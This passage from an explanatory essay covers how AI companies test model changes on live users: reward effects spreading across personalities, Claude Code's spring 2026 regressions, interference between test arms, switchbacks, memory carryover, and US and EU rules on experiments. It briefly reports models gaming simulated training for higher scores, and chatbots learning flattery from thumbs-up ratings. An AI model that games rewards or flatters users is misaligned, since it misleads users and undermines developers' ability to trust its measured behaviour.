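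Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is more likely in live training but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people with work to finish will object, and each complaint becomes "a bug report." The argument is convincing for broken tool calls, which a programmer can see at once, but weaker for faults that take time to appear. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, but a security hole may go unnoticed for a year. Relying on complaints also means that users have to deal with the faults they report.

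User feedback doesn't expose a fault that users like. At Meta, people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot thanked them and wished them a good night, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up would learn to flatter. People also seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, though they did to the answer that followed. Training on their ratings would have discouraged questions, the reverse of Composer's fault. Nie and colleagues therefore used predicted thumbs-up only to help choose training examples and kept it out of reinforcement learning.

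Long tasks make faults harder to correct, because a single score for a session of several hundred thousand tokens doesn't identify the bad decision. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a later method that adds written feedback on a particular fault, such as one bad tool call.

### A reward that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows why confining a change to one feature may not keep it small. ChatGPT offered several personalities, including a playful one called Nerdy, and OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for that style. The reward happened to favor creature metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

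The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, but during training the creatures also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. All the personalities share one set of weights. OpenAI also reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training, which reinforced the habit.

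Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but the word was still rare and nobody was alarmed at first. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026 and removed the reward. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. The company had to add an instruction to its coding assistant, Codex, to reduce the mentions.

Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. A tendency to agree too readily could spread in the same way from a "supportive" personality to the rest of a chatbot, but there would be no odd word to search for.

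### Three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic's account of its coding assistant's bad spring shows that overlapping changes can hide one another's effects, even when the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic published it on April 23, 2026, after weeks of complaints, and traced them to three changes:

| Change | Live in 2026 | Days | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | 34 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
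| Old reasoning deleted from resumed sessions | March 26 to April 10 | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | 4 | Worse code |

Lowering the reasoning effort was deliberate. Internal tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence, and a notice in the program explained the change.

The deletion was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. To make resuming a session cheaper, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once if the session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it again at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because the program had to keep reprocessing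 text it would otherwise have stored.

The bug passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case," but Willison had 11 of them open when he read the account and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. A change that is tiny on average across a product can still be large for people who work in a particular way.

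The April instruction capped final responses at 100 words and the text between tool calls at 25 words. Anthropic found the 3% drop only during the investigation, through ablations like xAI's. The drop appeared in both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic believes the limits caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

From March 26 to April 7, two of the faults were live together. A user might have met either, both or neither, depending on their settings and how long they left a session idle. None of the faults was live for six days after April 10. Then the word limits arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed worse code could just as easily have blamed the new model. The undisclosed plan-mode test had also given some subscribers shortened plans in March. To Anthropic, the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, and at first its own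 staff couldn't reproduce it. They took over a week to find the cause of the deletion bug. An internal experiment on message queuing made the bug harder to find, and an unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes how one customer, Stella Laurenzo, could see the pattern in her own records. She audited 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms she reported are consistent with it.

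If the company had randomly assigned each change independently, it could have isolated the effect of the word limits by comparing users with and without them, since the other changes would have been about equally common in both groups. It could also have checked whether the limits did more harm when combined with another change.

Anthropic promised instead to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, to keep testing the effect of individual lines, and to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as customers. It also promised soak periods and gradual rollouts. These are all good measures, but a soak period helps only if the change meets the conditions that trigger the fault. Testers who start a new session every morning could use a version with the deletion bug for a month and never see it. Soaking is also difficult when a product changes often.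 Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists about 130 new versions between April 20 and September 18, 2026, so about six other versions come out while a change soaks for a week.

### Measuring the size of a step

The length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, and so is a reward score, as version 12 showed. A developer has to compare what the old and new versions write in response to the same prompts. A common measure in reinforcement learning is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

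D = Σ new(y) × ln(new(y) / old(y)),

where old(y) and new(y) are the probabilities that the two versions give reply y, and the sum runs over all possible replies. It is zero if the versions behave identically.

Averaged over all prompts, though, D can hide the changes that matter most. Suppose the old version gives a harmful reply to 1% of messages from people in crisis, and the new version does so 50% of the time. D for those messages is about 1.6 if we count only whether the reply is harmful. If they are one message in a thousand, they add just 0.0016 to the average. If the new version also opens 55% of all its replies with a compliment, up from 50%, that adds 0.005, about three times as much as the change in harmful replies.

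The starting point from which D is measured also matters. Meta's training includes a penalty based on D, but it measures the distance from a moving average of the model's own earlier checkpoints. Because this average moves with the model, the penalty slows the drift without limiting its total size.

A better approach is to sort the test prompts by kind and measure the size of a change by the largest shift in any kind. The kinds should include rare and awkward ones, such as messages from people in distress, very long conversations and sessions that resume after a break. For each kind, the developer measures how often the model agrees, refuses, asks a question or makes a broken tool call. Chatbot replies vary at random, so the developer should also run the old version twice to see how much its results differ between runs. Detecting a rise in bad replies from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 replies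 from each version, which are easy to collect because no user has to read them. With dozens of kinds, some will seem to shift by chance, and the developer can retest those with new prompts. The developer can compare the new version with the previous release to find sudden jumps, and with a fixed version from months ago to find gradual drift.

The version that the developer tests should contain everything that will ship together. OpenAI learned this from GPT-4o, whose April 2025 changes had each looked beneficial alone. For example, a coding model might complete 80% of its tasks. Limiting its words between tool calls does no harm, because it can still explain its work at the end, and limiting its final response does no harm, because it can explain its work along the way. With both limits, the rate falls to 77%. Adding each limit to the old prompt separately would not reveal this loss, but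 removing either one from the finished prompt would restore the 3 points. If instead either limit alone were enough to cause the whole loss, removing just one would make no difference, and only adding them separately would expose the problem. For ten changes, testing each one added alone and each one removed alone takes 22 versions, including the old and finished ones, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

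Some faults will get through anyway, so the developer should decide before the release what would trigger a rollback, who can order it and how long it may take. If a share q of users has the new version, the exposure per user of the service is

q × (time to notice + time to reverse).

Grok's faulty version reached all users for 16 hours. A rollout to 5% of users could run for 13 days before it caused as much total exposure. Companies should also keep their last good version ready, so that they can restore it first and investigate afterwards. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause of the deletion bug. Someone also has to check that the rollback worked. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user reported that the instructions to be brief were still in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

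In a live training loop, going back one version is rarely enough. If Cursor took two days to notice a fault, nine or ten checkpoints might have it, and the feedback from all of them would already be in the training data. Cursor would have to restore a checkpoint from before the fault and discard that feedback, or the next round of training could bring the fault back.

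## Do the test groups stay separate?

Feedback from one arm of an experiment can also affect the other. If reactions from both arms train the same model, people in the control arm get a slightly different version than they would have without the test. This is a form of interference, in which one user's assignment affects another user's outcome.

To define its absence, let A be the full list of assignments, with Aᵢ = 1 if user i gets the new version and 0 if she keeps the old one. Her outcome might depend on the whole list, so call it Yᵢ(A). The no-interference assumption is that

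Yᵢ(A) = Yᵢ(A′) whenever Aᵢ = A′ᵢ.

The formal statement means that if a user's own version stays the same, changing other people's versions makes no difference to her. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) credits it to the statistician Donald Rubin.

In *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) explain why an A/B test is biased when there is interference, meaning that the version one user gets affects other users' outcomes. Suppose a share p of users gets the new version, and let T(p) and C(p) be the average outcomes in the treatment and control arms. The test estimates T(p) − C(p), but the company wants to know T(1) − C(0), the difference between giving everyone the new version and giving everyone the old one. Without interference, neither average depends on p, so the two differences are equal. With interference,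 they can even have opposite signs.

For example, let each user's outcome be a baseline b, plus 2 if she has the new version, minus 3 times the share of all users who have it:

| Share with the new version | Treatment arm | Control arm | Difference | Average of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | b | – | b |
| 10% | b + 1.7 | b − 0.3 | +2 | b − 0.1 |
| 50% | b + 0.5 | b − 1.5 | +2 | b − 0.5 |
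| 100% | b − 1 | – | – | b − 1 |

Both arms have the same loss, so it cancels out when the company subtracts one arm's result from the other's. The test therefore shows a gain of 2 at any size, even though a full launch leaves everyone worse off by 1. More data only makes the company more confident in the measured gain.

The last column can help catch the mistake. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) suggests watching the average across all users during a ramp-up. If it gets worse as the apparently better version reaches more people, the test may have picked the wrong version. The check was designed for recommendation algorithms that share data, but it works here too. A holiday could also lower the average, so it is safer to compare regions where different shares of users get that version at the same time.

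### Shared servers

Netflix ran into this problem during the pandemic, when it limited the bitrate of its videos, the amount of data they use per second, to relieve crowded networks. It had evidence that the limit reduced congestion, but in an A/B test, throughput, the speed at which data reached viewers, was 5% lower for videos with the limit.

Spang and colleagues compared two very similar network links to the same internet provider. For five days, Netflix limited 95% of viewing sessions on the first link and 5% on the second. Within each link, the limited sessions again had about 5% lower throughput than the rest. But compared with unlimited sessions on the second link, throughput on the first link was 12% higher for limited sessions and 16% higher for the few unlimited ones. Limiting most sessions on the first link had freed capacity for every session on it, including the control group.

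AI services share computing capacity in much the same way. In April 2026 Anthropic said that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours," and it had already tightened usage limits at those times (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). A version that generates longer reasoning may therefore slow down other people's answers or use capacity that would have allowed them higher limits.

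In the simplest model of a queue, the average time to answer a request is

processing time / (1 − load),

where load is the share of the time that the server is busy. At 80% load, an answer takes 5 times its processing time. Suppose a new version needs 20% more computing per request. Testing it on 5% of users raises the load to 80.8% and the multiple to 5.2, which nobody would notice. At 50% of users the multiple is 8.3, and at full launch it is 25. Both arms wait in the same queue, so comparing them misses most of the delay at every stage. A real service has many servers and would limit usage before delays got that long, but it too can have plenty of capacity for a test and too little for a launch.

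Staff can also be a bottleneck. If a more sensitive detector in the treatment arm sends more conversations to the reviewers who look for suicide risk, urgent cases from the control arm may wait longer. *Operational Dosage* (2024) examines how these capacity limits affect an experiment's statistical power and estimates.

A company can measure these effects with a switchback, giving nearly everyone the new version during some periods and the old version during others, in random order. Spang and colleagues recommend starting with periods of about a day. They used the Netflix data to imitate a five-day switchback and got results close to those from the two links. A simple before-and-after comparison got some measures wrong, probably because people watch differently at weekends.

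Switchbacks have much less power than their number of users suggests. Everyone in a period shares the same conditions, so analysts usually treat each period as a single data point. Four weeks of daily switching gives 28 data points, however many users the service has. With 14 days in each arm, the smallest effect the company can detect with 80% power is about as large as the ordinary day-to-day variation. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) describes a way to get more information from each day by switching several regions separately and keeping the two groups of regions balanced. This only helps if the regions don't share servers.

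Safety is the greater difficulty, because a switchback gives the new version to almost everyone for a day at a time, whereas a careful company starts with 1% of users. Spang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and accuracy, since only a full launch shows its exact effects. They suggest running both a small A/B test and a switchback confined to one network. An AI company could do the same in a region with its own servers. It could also send copies of stored requests to spare servers to measure how long answers would take, without exposing any users to the new version.

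Simulating people's reactions to a full launch is harder. Persson (2026) found in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* that language models' raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect measured on people in an archive of tests from the website Upworthy. Switchbacks are also a poor way to test a chatbot's personality, because they might change it every morning, and Replika's users suffered when their companion changed just once.

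### Learning from the other arm

A recommendation system learns from what people watch and influences what they watch next. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, gives the example of a video site testing a version that recommends more long videos. The site pools viewing data from both arms to train the models that predict what people will enjoy. The predictions change for everyone, so the control arm's recommendations change too.

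Brennan, Lin and colleagues looked for this effect in a large test that assigned whole countries to one version or the other (*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, 2023). The new version promoted recently published material. People in control countries also turned to newer material, and the shift was larger where their tastes overlapped more with those of treated countries. The researchers acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous proof, but the pattern is what we would expect if data from the treated countries had influenced recommendations elsewhere.

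Sharing data between test groups can make the worse version win. A recommender that always suggests whatever has done best so far can get stuck on a mediocre choice because it never tries anything else. If it shares data with a version that experiments, it learns from that version's trials, while only the other group's users see the failed suggestions. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, the test then favors the worse version on average. If the worse version is worse because it experiments too much, the test still favors the better one.

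Something similar could happen to a coding assistant such as Composer, which Cursor retrains on users' reactions. If Cursor tested a cautious version against a more adventurous one and trained both on all the reactions, the cautious version could learn what worked for the other, and the test would make caution look better than it is. The evidence so far comes from recommendations and advertising, so we don't know how large this bias is for chatbots.

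Training each version only on data from its own arm would keep the test groups separate, but a model usually gets worse with less data, and in a 5% test the new version would have far less than the old one. Brennan and colleagues describe a fairer test with two equal arms. For example, 5% of users could get the new version and another 5% the old one, while the other 90% would keep the old version but stay out of the comparison. Both versions in the test would still learn more slowly than after a full launch.

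Si would keep all the data but change how much each example counts. In training the new version, each example x gets the weight

P(treatment | x) / p,

where P(treatment | x) is the chance that an example like x came from the treatment arm. Suppose the arms are equal in size, and long videos make up 60% of recommendations in the treatment arm and 30% in the control arm, so 45% of the pool. A long video has a 2/3 chance of coming from the treatment arm, which gives it a weight of 4/3. With that weight, long videos count for 60% of the training data, as they would if everyone had the new version. The method did well in Si's simulations, but it requires a good estimate of those chances. Two chatbots may also write so differently that it is nearly always clear which one produced a reply. Almost all the weight then goes to the arm's own data, and the company is back to training on less.

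Advertising researchers have tried a compromise between sharing all of an old model's records with a new one and sharing none. In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) trained a new model on its own records and on the old model's records where the two models would have made similar choices. In a simulation, the best filter kept about a fifth of the old model's records and did better than sharing everything or nothing. They then ran a three-day live test for one advertiser. Their standard for comparison was a model that had served all the traffic before the test, which averaged 19.6 per click in local currency. Full sharing averaged 9.7, no sharing 10.7, and two filtered versions 20.0 and 24.9. The filters look better, but the confidence interval for the last figure runs from 11 to 131, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

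### What an assistant remembers

A version can also affect the same user after she has stopped using it. *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) calls such delayed effects carryover. Suppose a flattering version of a chatbot saves a note that a user is a brilliant investor. After a rollback, the older, less flattering version reads the note and adjusts its advice, and the user may still believe she is a brilliant investor.

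In a switchback, carryover makes the two versions look more alike than they are, or makes one version's faults show up in the other's results. The usual precaution is a washout period after each switch, when the company collects no results. If it switches weekly and discards the first two days of each week, it loses 29% of its data. It could switch less often instead, but it would then have fewer periods to compare. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) finds that switching less often is better when carryover lasts a long time, and switching more often is better when the immediate effect is relatively large.

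*Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) offers a correction for carryover that lasts a known time. But a saved memory can last until someone deletes it, so waiting won't remove its effect. A company can record which version wrote each memory and hide a version's memories after rolling it back, though it should let users keep any they want. It can also randomly reassign all users before the next A/B test. Old memories will then be about equally common in both groups and won't bias the comparison, but they can still harm the people who have them.

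### Teams and regions

Coworkers share documents and code, so the version one person gets can affect another person's work. If a company assigns each member of a five-person team separately to one of two equal arms, the chance that all five get the same version is only 1 in 16. A programmer in the control arm may then have to fix bugs left by a colleague's new assistant. The colleague seems faster and she seems slower, so part of the new version's measured gain is time that she lost.

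Cluster randomization avoids this by assigning the whole team to one version. It costs power because teammates resemble one another, so ten people on one team provide less information than ten strangers. For clusters of m people, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ measures how alike people in the same cluster are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. The earlier test of a 1.5-point gain in returning users needed around 17,000 people in each arm. With teams of ten and ρ at 0.1, it needs about 32,000. Regions are much more expensive. With 10,000 users in each region and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 101, so the test needs 1.7 million people in each arm, or more than 340 regions altogether. A company that randomizes by country would run out of countries.

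Clusters also affect each other, since teams work with other teams and people read foreign websites. In simulations, Brennan and colleagues found that clustering removed less of the bias caused by shared training data than separating the data did. Unlike separation, though, clustering did not reduce the data each version learned from.

### Agents that meet

Agents in different test groups can also compete with each other, because they can act in the same market. Suppose 1,000 users ask their agents to book medical appointments, 500 are available, and a new version checks for cancellations every minute. With half the users in each group, the new version might get 400 appointments and the old one 100. After a full launch, there would still be only 500 appointments, and the clinics' websites would receive far more requests. Spang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a laboratory network, where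 programs that opened two connections got twice the throughput of those that opened one. When all ten programs opened two, none gained throughput, and the share of data they had to resend tripled.

Agents can influence one another by talking, too. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave eight copies of a Qwen model a budget to divide and gave each copy a private briefing. The copies talked in pairs over 30 rounds. Before and after, they filled in a short personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that had the same briefings but did not talk.

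Copies that spent the same number of steps writing alone showed about three-quarters of this extra shift, and the rest was small enough to be chance. A long history therefore seems to change an agent's answers whether or not it meets other agents. But agents that have talked share part of that history, so Zheng and colleagues are right to count each group as one data point, which gives their main condition eight data points from 64 agents.

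The same rule applies to agents working in one code repository. A company should assign the whole repository to one version and count it as one data point, even if hundreds of agents work in it. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) notes that when agents affect one another, it is also hard to tell which of them caused a harmful behavior.

### Several experiments at once

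Large companies run many experiments on the same users at once. Assigning users independently for each experiment keeps the comparisons fair, as it would have for Claude Code's overlapping changes. But each test then measures a change's average effect across whatever else is running. Some users also get more than one change. If two changes each go to 10% of users, about 1% get both, and the two may be harmful together even if neither is harmful alone.

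Exclusive layers prevent such combinations. A layer is a set of experiments in which each user can be in only one. With ten equal experiments in a layer, each gets a tenth of the users, and the smallest effect it can detect is about 3.2 times as large as it would be with all of them. So it makes sense to reserve layers for changes that could plausibly be dangerous together, such as a more persuasive tone and a better memory for personal details. Layers only limit which experiments a user is in, so users in different experiments still share servers and training data.

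### People outside the test

In April 2026, an Anthropic experiment affected far more people than the company had intended. On April 21, its pricing pages stopped listing Claude Code in the $20-a-month Pro plan, as Zitron (2026) reported in *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan*. Only the Max plans, at $100 and $200, still included it. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said the change was a small test on about 2% of new individual sign-ups and did not affect existing subscribers. But every visitor could see the change, and Anthropic had also removed Pro from its support instructions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown*.

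*Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (Willison, 2026) describes how this affected people outside the test. Willison spent an hour trying to find out what had happened and began to doubt whether he should keep teaching a tool that his students might not be able to afford. Others were frightened or angry that they might lose a service they relied on. Anthropic restored the pages within hours. Avasare said that changing them had been a mistake and that the confusion of "the 98% of folks not part of the experiment" was understandable, but he did not say that the test itself had ended. *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that Claude Code was still part of the Pro plan in July, and *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026) reported that Pro subscribers would get higher limits from September.

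Changing the public pages could also have spoiled the experiment. Suppose that 10% of visitors normally buy Pro, but only 6% do if they think it lacks Claude Code. If half the control arm had seen the changed page and believed it, 8% of that arm would have bought Pro, and the test would have shown a loss of 2 points instead of 4. If the whole arm had, the test would have shown no loss. The Decoder links the episode to a shortage of computing capacity. If Anthropic hoped to free up capacity for its other customers, a test on 2% of new sign-ups was much too small to show whether that would work.

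Confusion over a price is a mild harm that the company could quickly correct, but other tests can do more harm to people who have never used the product. Limiting a test to 1% of users limits who can post with the new version but not who reads the posts. Reddit users in the Zurich study later learned that they had been exposed in this way. If 10,000 people each post one AI-written reply a day and 300 people read each reply, those replies are read 3 million times a day.

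Harm to outsiders can also exceed the benefit to participants. In the example at the start, a test on 10% of a million users gives 100,000 people a gain of 1.7 each, or 170,000 in total. The other 900,000 lose 0.3 each, or 270,000. Asking participants for consent would not prevent this, because they gain from the test and so have reason to agree. They also can't consent on behalf of the other users.

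A company can look for some of this harm directly. It can compare the control arm with users in regions where no test is running, count how often coworkers undo an agent's changes, or let recipients report a message. It usually has no way to follow up with people who don't have an account, and tracking them would be a further intrusion. During early tests, the company can make an agent hold posts, purchases and messages until the user approves them. The user can then stop an obvious mistake, but may not notice harm to a stranger, or may not mind it.

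## Who has to approve an experiment on users?

Bystanders and most users don't know an experiment is happening, so they can't refuse it, and somebody else would have to refuse for them. A university researcher usually needs permission from an ethics board to change what people read, while an engineer at a chatbot company can usually make the same change with only the agreement of colleagues.

### American research rules

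The main American rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, apply to studies that a federal agency conducts or pays for. The researcher must first get approval from an institutional review board (IRB) of at least five people, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The board weighs the risks against the benefits, checks how the researcher will ask for consent, and can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

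A board can waive the requirement for participants' consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable otherwise. Michelle Meyer argued in 2014 that a board might reasonably have approved Facebook's feed experiment on those grounds. Some brief, harmless experiments on adults are exempt from most of the rules if the participants agree beforehand. In these experiments, researchers may even deceive participants who have agreed to be misled. This is similar to Sissela Bok's idea of approving a type of secret in advance.

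Most company experiments fall outside the Common Rule because they use no federal money. Many would also fall outside its definition of research, which covers only investigations designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge." A company that tests two versions to decide which to release can say that it is only making a business decision. Oddly, the same experiment looks more like research if the company plans to publish the results.

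Some experiments need board review even without federal funding. The Food and Drug Administration requires it for clinical studies of the products it regulates, so a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could need it. Maryland extends the federal rules to all research on people in the state. Law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued in 2014 that Facebook and OkCupid had broken the Maryland law, but Facebook replied that the law did not apply.

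### What consumer protection adds

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceptively. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them, as OkCupid's false match percentages plausibly did. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Injury from a secret test could easily count as unavoidable, because users don't know about the test, but the FTC would still have to show that the injury was substantial. A slightly worse plan from a coding assistant probably wouldn't meet that standard.

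In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry. Such a study can lead to a report or provide evidence for later cases, but the FTC cannot use it alone to penalize companies or require them to seek approval for experiments.

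The following summer, the commission opened an investigation into whether Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had broken consumer law. The first news reports did not describe the conduct under examination, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The FTC confirmed the investigation a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*.

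The FTC can punish a company only after it has run a harmful experiment. The prospect of punishment may make other companies more careful, but no company has to show the commission its plans beforehand.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires permission for some tests. Article 60 lets a company test certain high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market, if it meets a list of conditions. The company must submit a test plan to the national market surveillance authority, which has 30 days to respond. If the authority doesn't respond in that time, the test counts as approved in countries whose law allows tacit approval. The company must also register the test, which can run for six months, with one extension of up to six more.

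People in the test must give informed consent. Article 61 requires the company to tell them the purpose of the test, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause and how they can have the system's output reversed or disregarded. The company must keep a dated record of each person's consent and give them a copy. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and the authority can inspect it without notice. After a serious incident, the company must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test until it does.

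Reversibility is the Article 60 condition that fits chatbots worst. It requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is possible when a hiring system rejects an applicant, because the employer can reconsider, but not when a chatbot has flattered a user for a month.

The EU amended the act in 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The changes entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the necessary technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. For systems used in fields such as employment and education, the deadline moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to Tech Jack Solutions' report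 on the provisional text.

The testing rules in Articles 60 and 61 were not postponed and began to apply on August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives the same date for the new provisions that widen them. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that, before the amendment, Article 60 covered only systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for. The new *Article 60a* also lets member states allow tests of AI in another group of regulated products, including cars, aircraft and ships.

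Article 60 of the AI Act normally doesn't cover a general chatbot. The act's list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants, grading students and assessing loan applicants, and a chatbot that its developer offers for general conversation isn't designed for any of these. A version sold for screening job applicants would be high-risk, but Article 60 covers tests before a system goes on the market, so it doesn't fit an A/B test of a product that people already use. The act exempts research and development before release, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exemption still doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

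Other parts of the act do apply to chatbots. They prohibit manipulative techniques that distort people's behavior and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. They also prohibit exploiting vulnerabilities due to age or disability. These prohibitions limit what a company may put in the treatment arm, but they don't require anyone to approve the experiment.

European data-protection law also requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data in an experiment and to tell people what it uses their data for. Consent is one basis, but companies often rely instead on their "legitimate interests." They must weigh these against the user's interests, and the user has a right to object. If the processing is likely to put people at high risk, the company must assess that risk in writing before it starts. A regulator can order a company to stop processing data, as Italy's did with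 Replika.

Health data has stronger protection, and using it usually requires explicit consent. A classifier that flags signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts produces health data about the people it flags, so a company may need a stronger legal basis to measure harm to users than to run the version of the system that causes it. Data-protection law regulates how a company uses information about users, and only indirectly how it treats them.

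### Proposals for consent and review

In 2019, US senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the DETOUR Act, which would have applied to online companies with more than 100 million authenticated users, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The bill would have barred these companies from dividing users into groups for behavioral or psychological experiments "except with the informed consent of each user involved," as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chart 1 Federal Privacy Bills* (2023).

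The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019) noted that terms of service would not count as consent and that children under 13 could not give consent. Companies would also have had to disclose, at least every three months, any experiments meant to increase engagement or sales.

Each company would need an independent review board. In the 2019 House version, which Bill Sponsor reproduces, the board could approve an experiment, require changes or reject it. A company that had obtained consent improperly and couldn't correct this within 48 hours would have had to end the experiment. A later U.S. Senate text was more lenient. If a company failed to get proper consent within two business days, it could remove the affected users' data, and would have had to end the experiment only if it couldn't.

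The board would have had little real independence. The version of the bill before the U.S. Congress in 2021 defined it as a group "formally designated by a large online operator," so the company would have chosen its own reviewers.

The American Action Forum, a center-right research group, objected that the bill would massively extend the FTC's authority. The bill also defined experiments very broadly, to include the study of people's "overt or observable actions." Clicks are observable actions, so Bing's test of longer headlines might have required every user's consent. At Bing's rate of about 40 experiments every working day, a board that spent only 15 minutes on each would need ten hours a day. Senators reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but no version became law.

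The DETOUR Act would also have written Meyer's A/B illusion into law. A company would have needed every user's consent to give half of them a colder chatbot and compare them with the rest, but the rule on experiments would not have applied if it gave all of them the colder chatbot without a comparison. The bill would separately have banned interfaces that impair people's autonomy, but a change in tone might not have qualified.

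Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggested a lighter system in 2013, before the argument over Facebook's study. Companies would set up "consumer subject review boards," small committees with varied expertise that would judge studies of consumers by principles like those used in medical research. A company whose board approved a study might get some protection from regulators, which would give companies a reason to submit their studies. Calo offered this as a thought experiment. The protection is the riskiest part, because a company could use a friendly board to protect an experiment that a regulator would have punished.

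California's 2025 law on companion chatbots takes a different approach. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, from July 2027, to report each year on how they use it. For these reports, operators must measure suicidal thinking with evidence-based methods. The law therefore makes companies look for one kind of harm without requiring permission for each test.

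### Review inside companies

Facebook set up its own review after the feed experiment. In October 2014 it announced that it would give extra scrutiny to planned studies of particular groups or of deeply personal matters such as emotions. Two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the process in 2016. A manager with relevant expertise reviewed each proposal and either approved it as routine or sent it to a standing group of five employees, who could consult outsiders. The group considered the value of the research, the possible harm, what users would expect and how the company would protect their data.

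Facebook's review process was an improvement because someone other than the experimenter now had to consider whether a study would hurt people. But the manager decided which studies were routine, and the reviewers worked for Facebook. Ordinary product tests also did not necessarily count as research, even though a test designed to increase time spent on the site could affect users' moods as much as a study of mood could.

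AI companies have published more about how they approve new models than how they approve experiments. OpenAI's update on its voluntary commitments (2025) described a Safety Advisory Group that evaluates risks and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, who make the decisions. It also described a board committee that oversees major releases. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a redesigned internal standard for managing risk across the company.

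These arrangements can stop a valuable product, as OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows. They suit large decisions about capable models. A two-line change to a system prompt seems much smaller, but three lines in Grok's prompt caused a scandal. In Anthropic's plan-mode test, the engineer who had started the experiment ended it after a customer complained.

Reviewers also need time. OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week in 2024, according to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal. A company representative said the team had prepared for weeks with practice runs and had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. A fallback like this makes it much easier to reject the new version, because the company can still launch something on the promised date.

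### The Bing test in India

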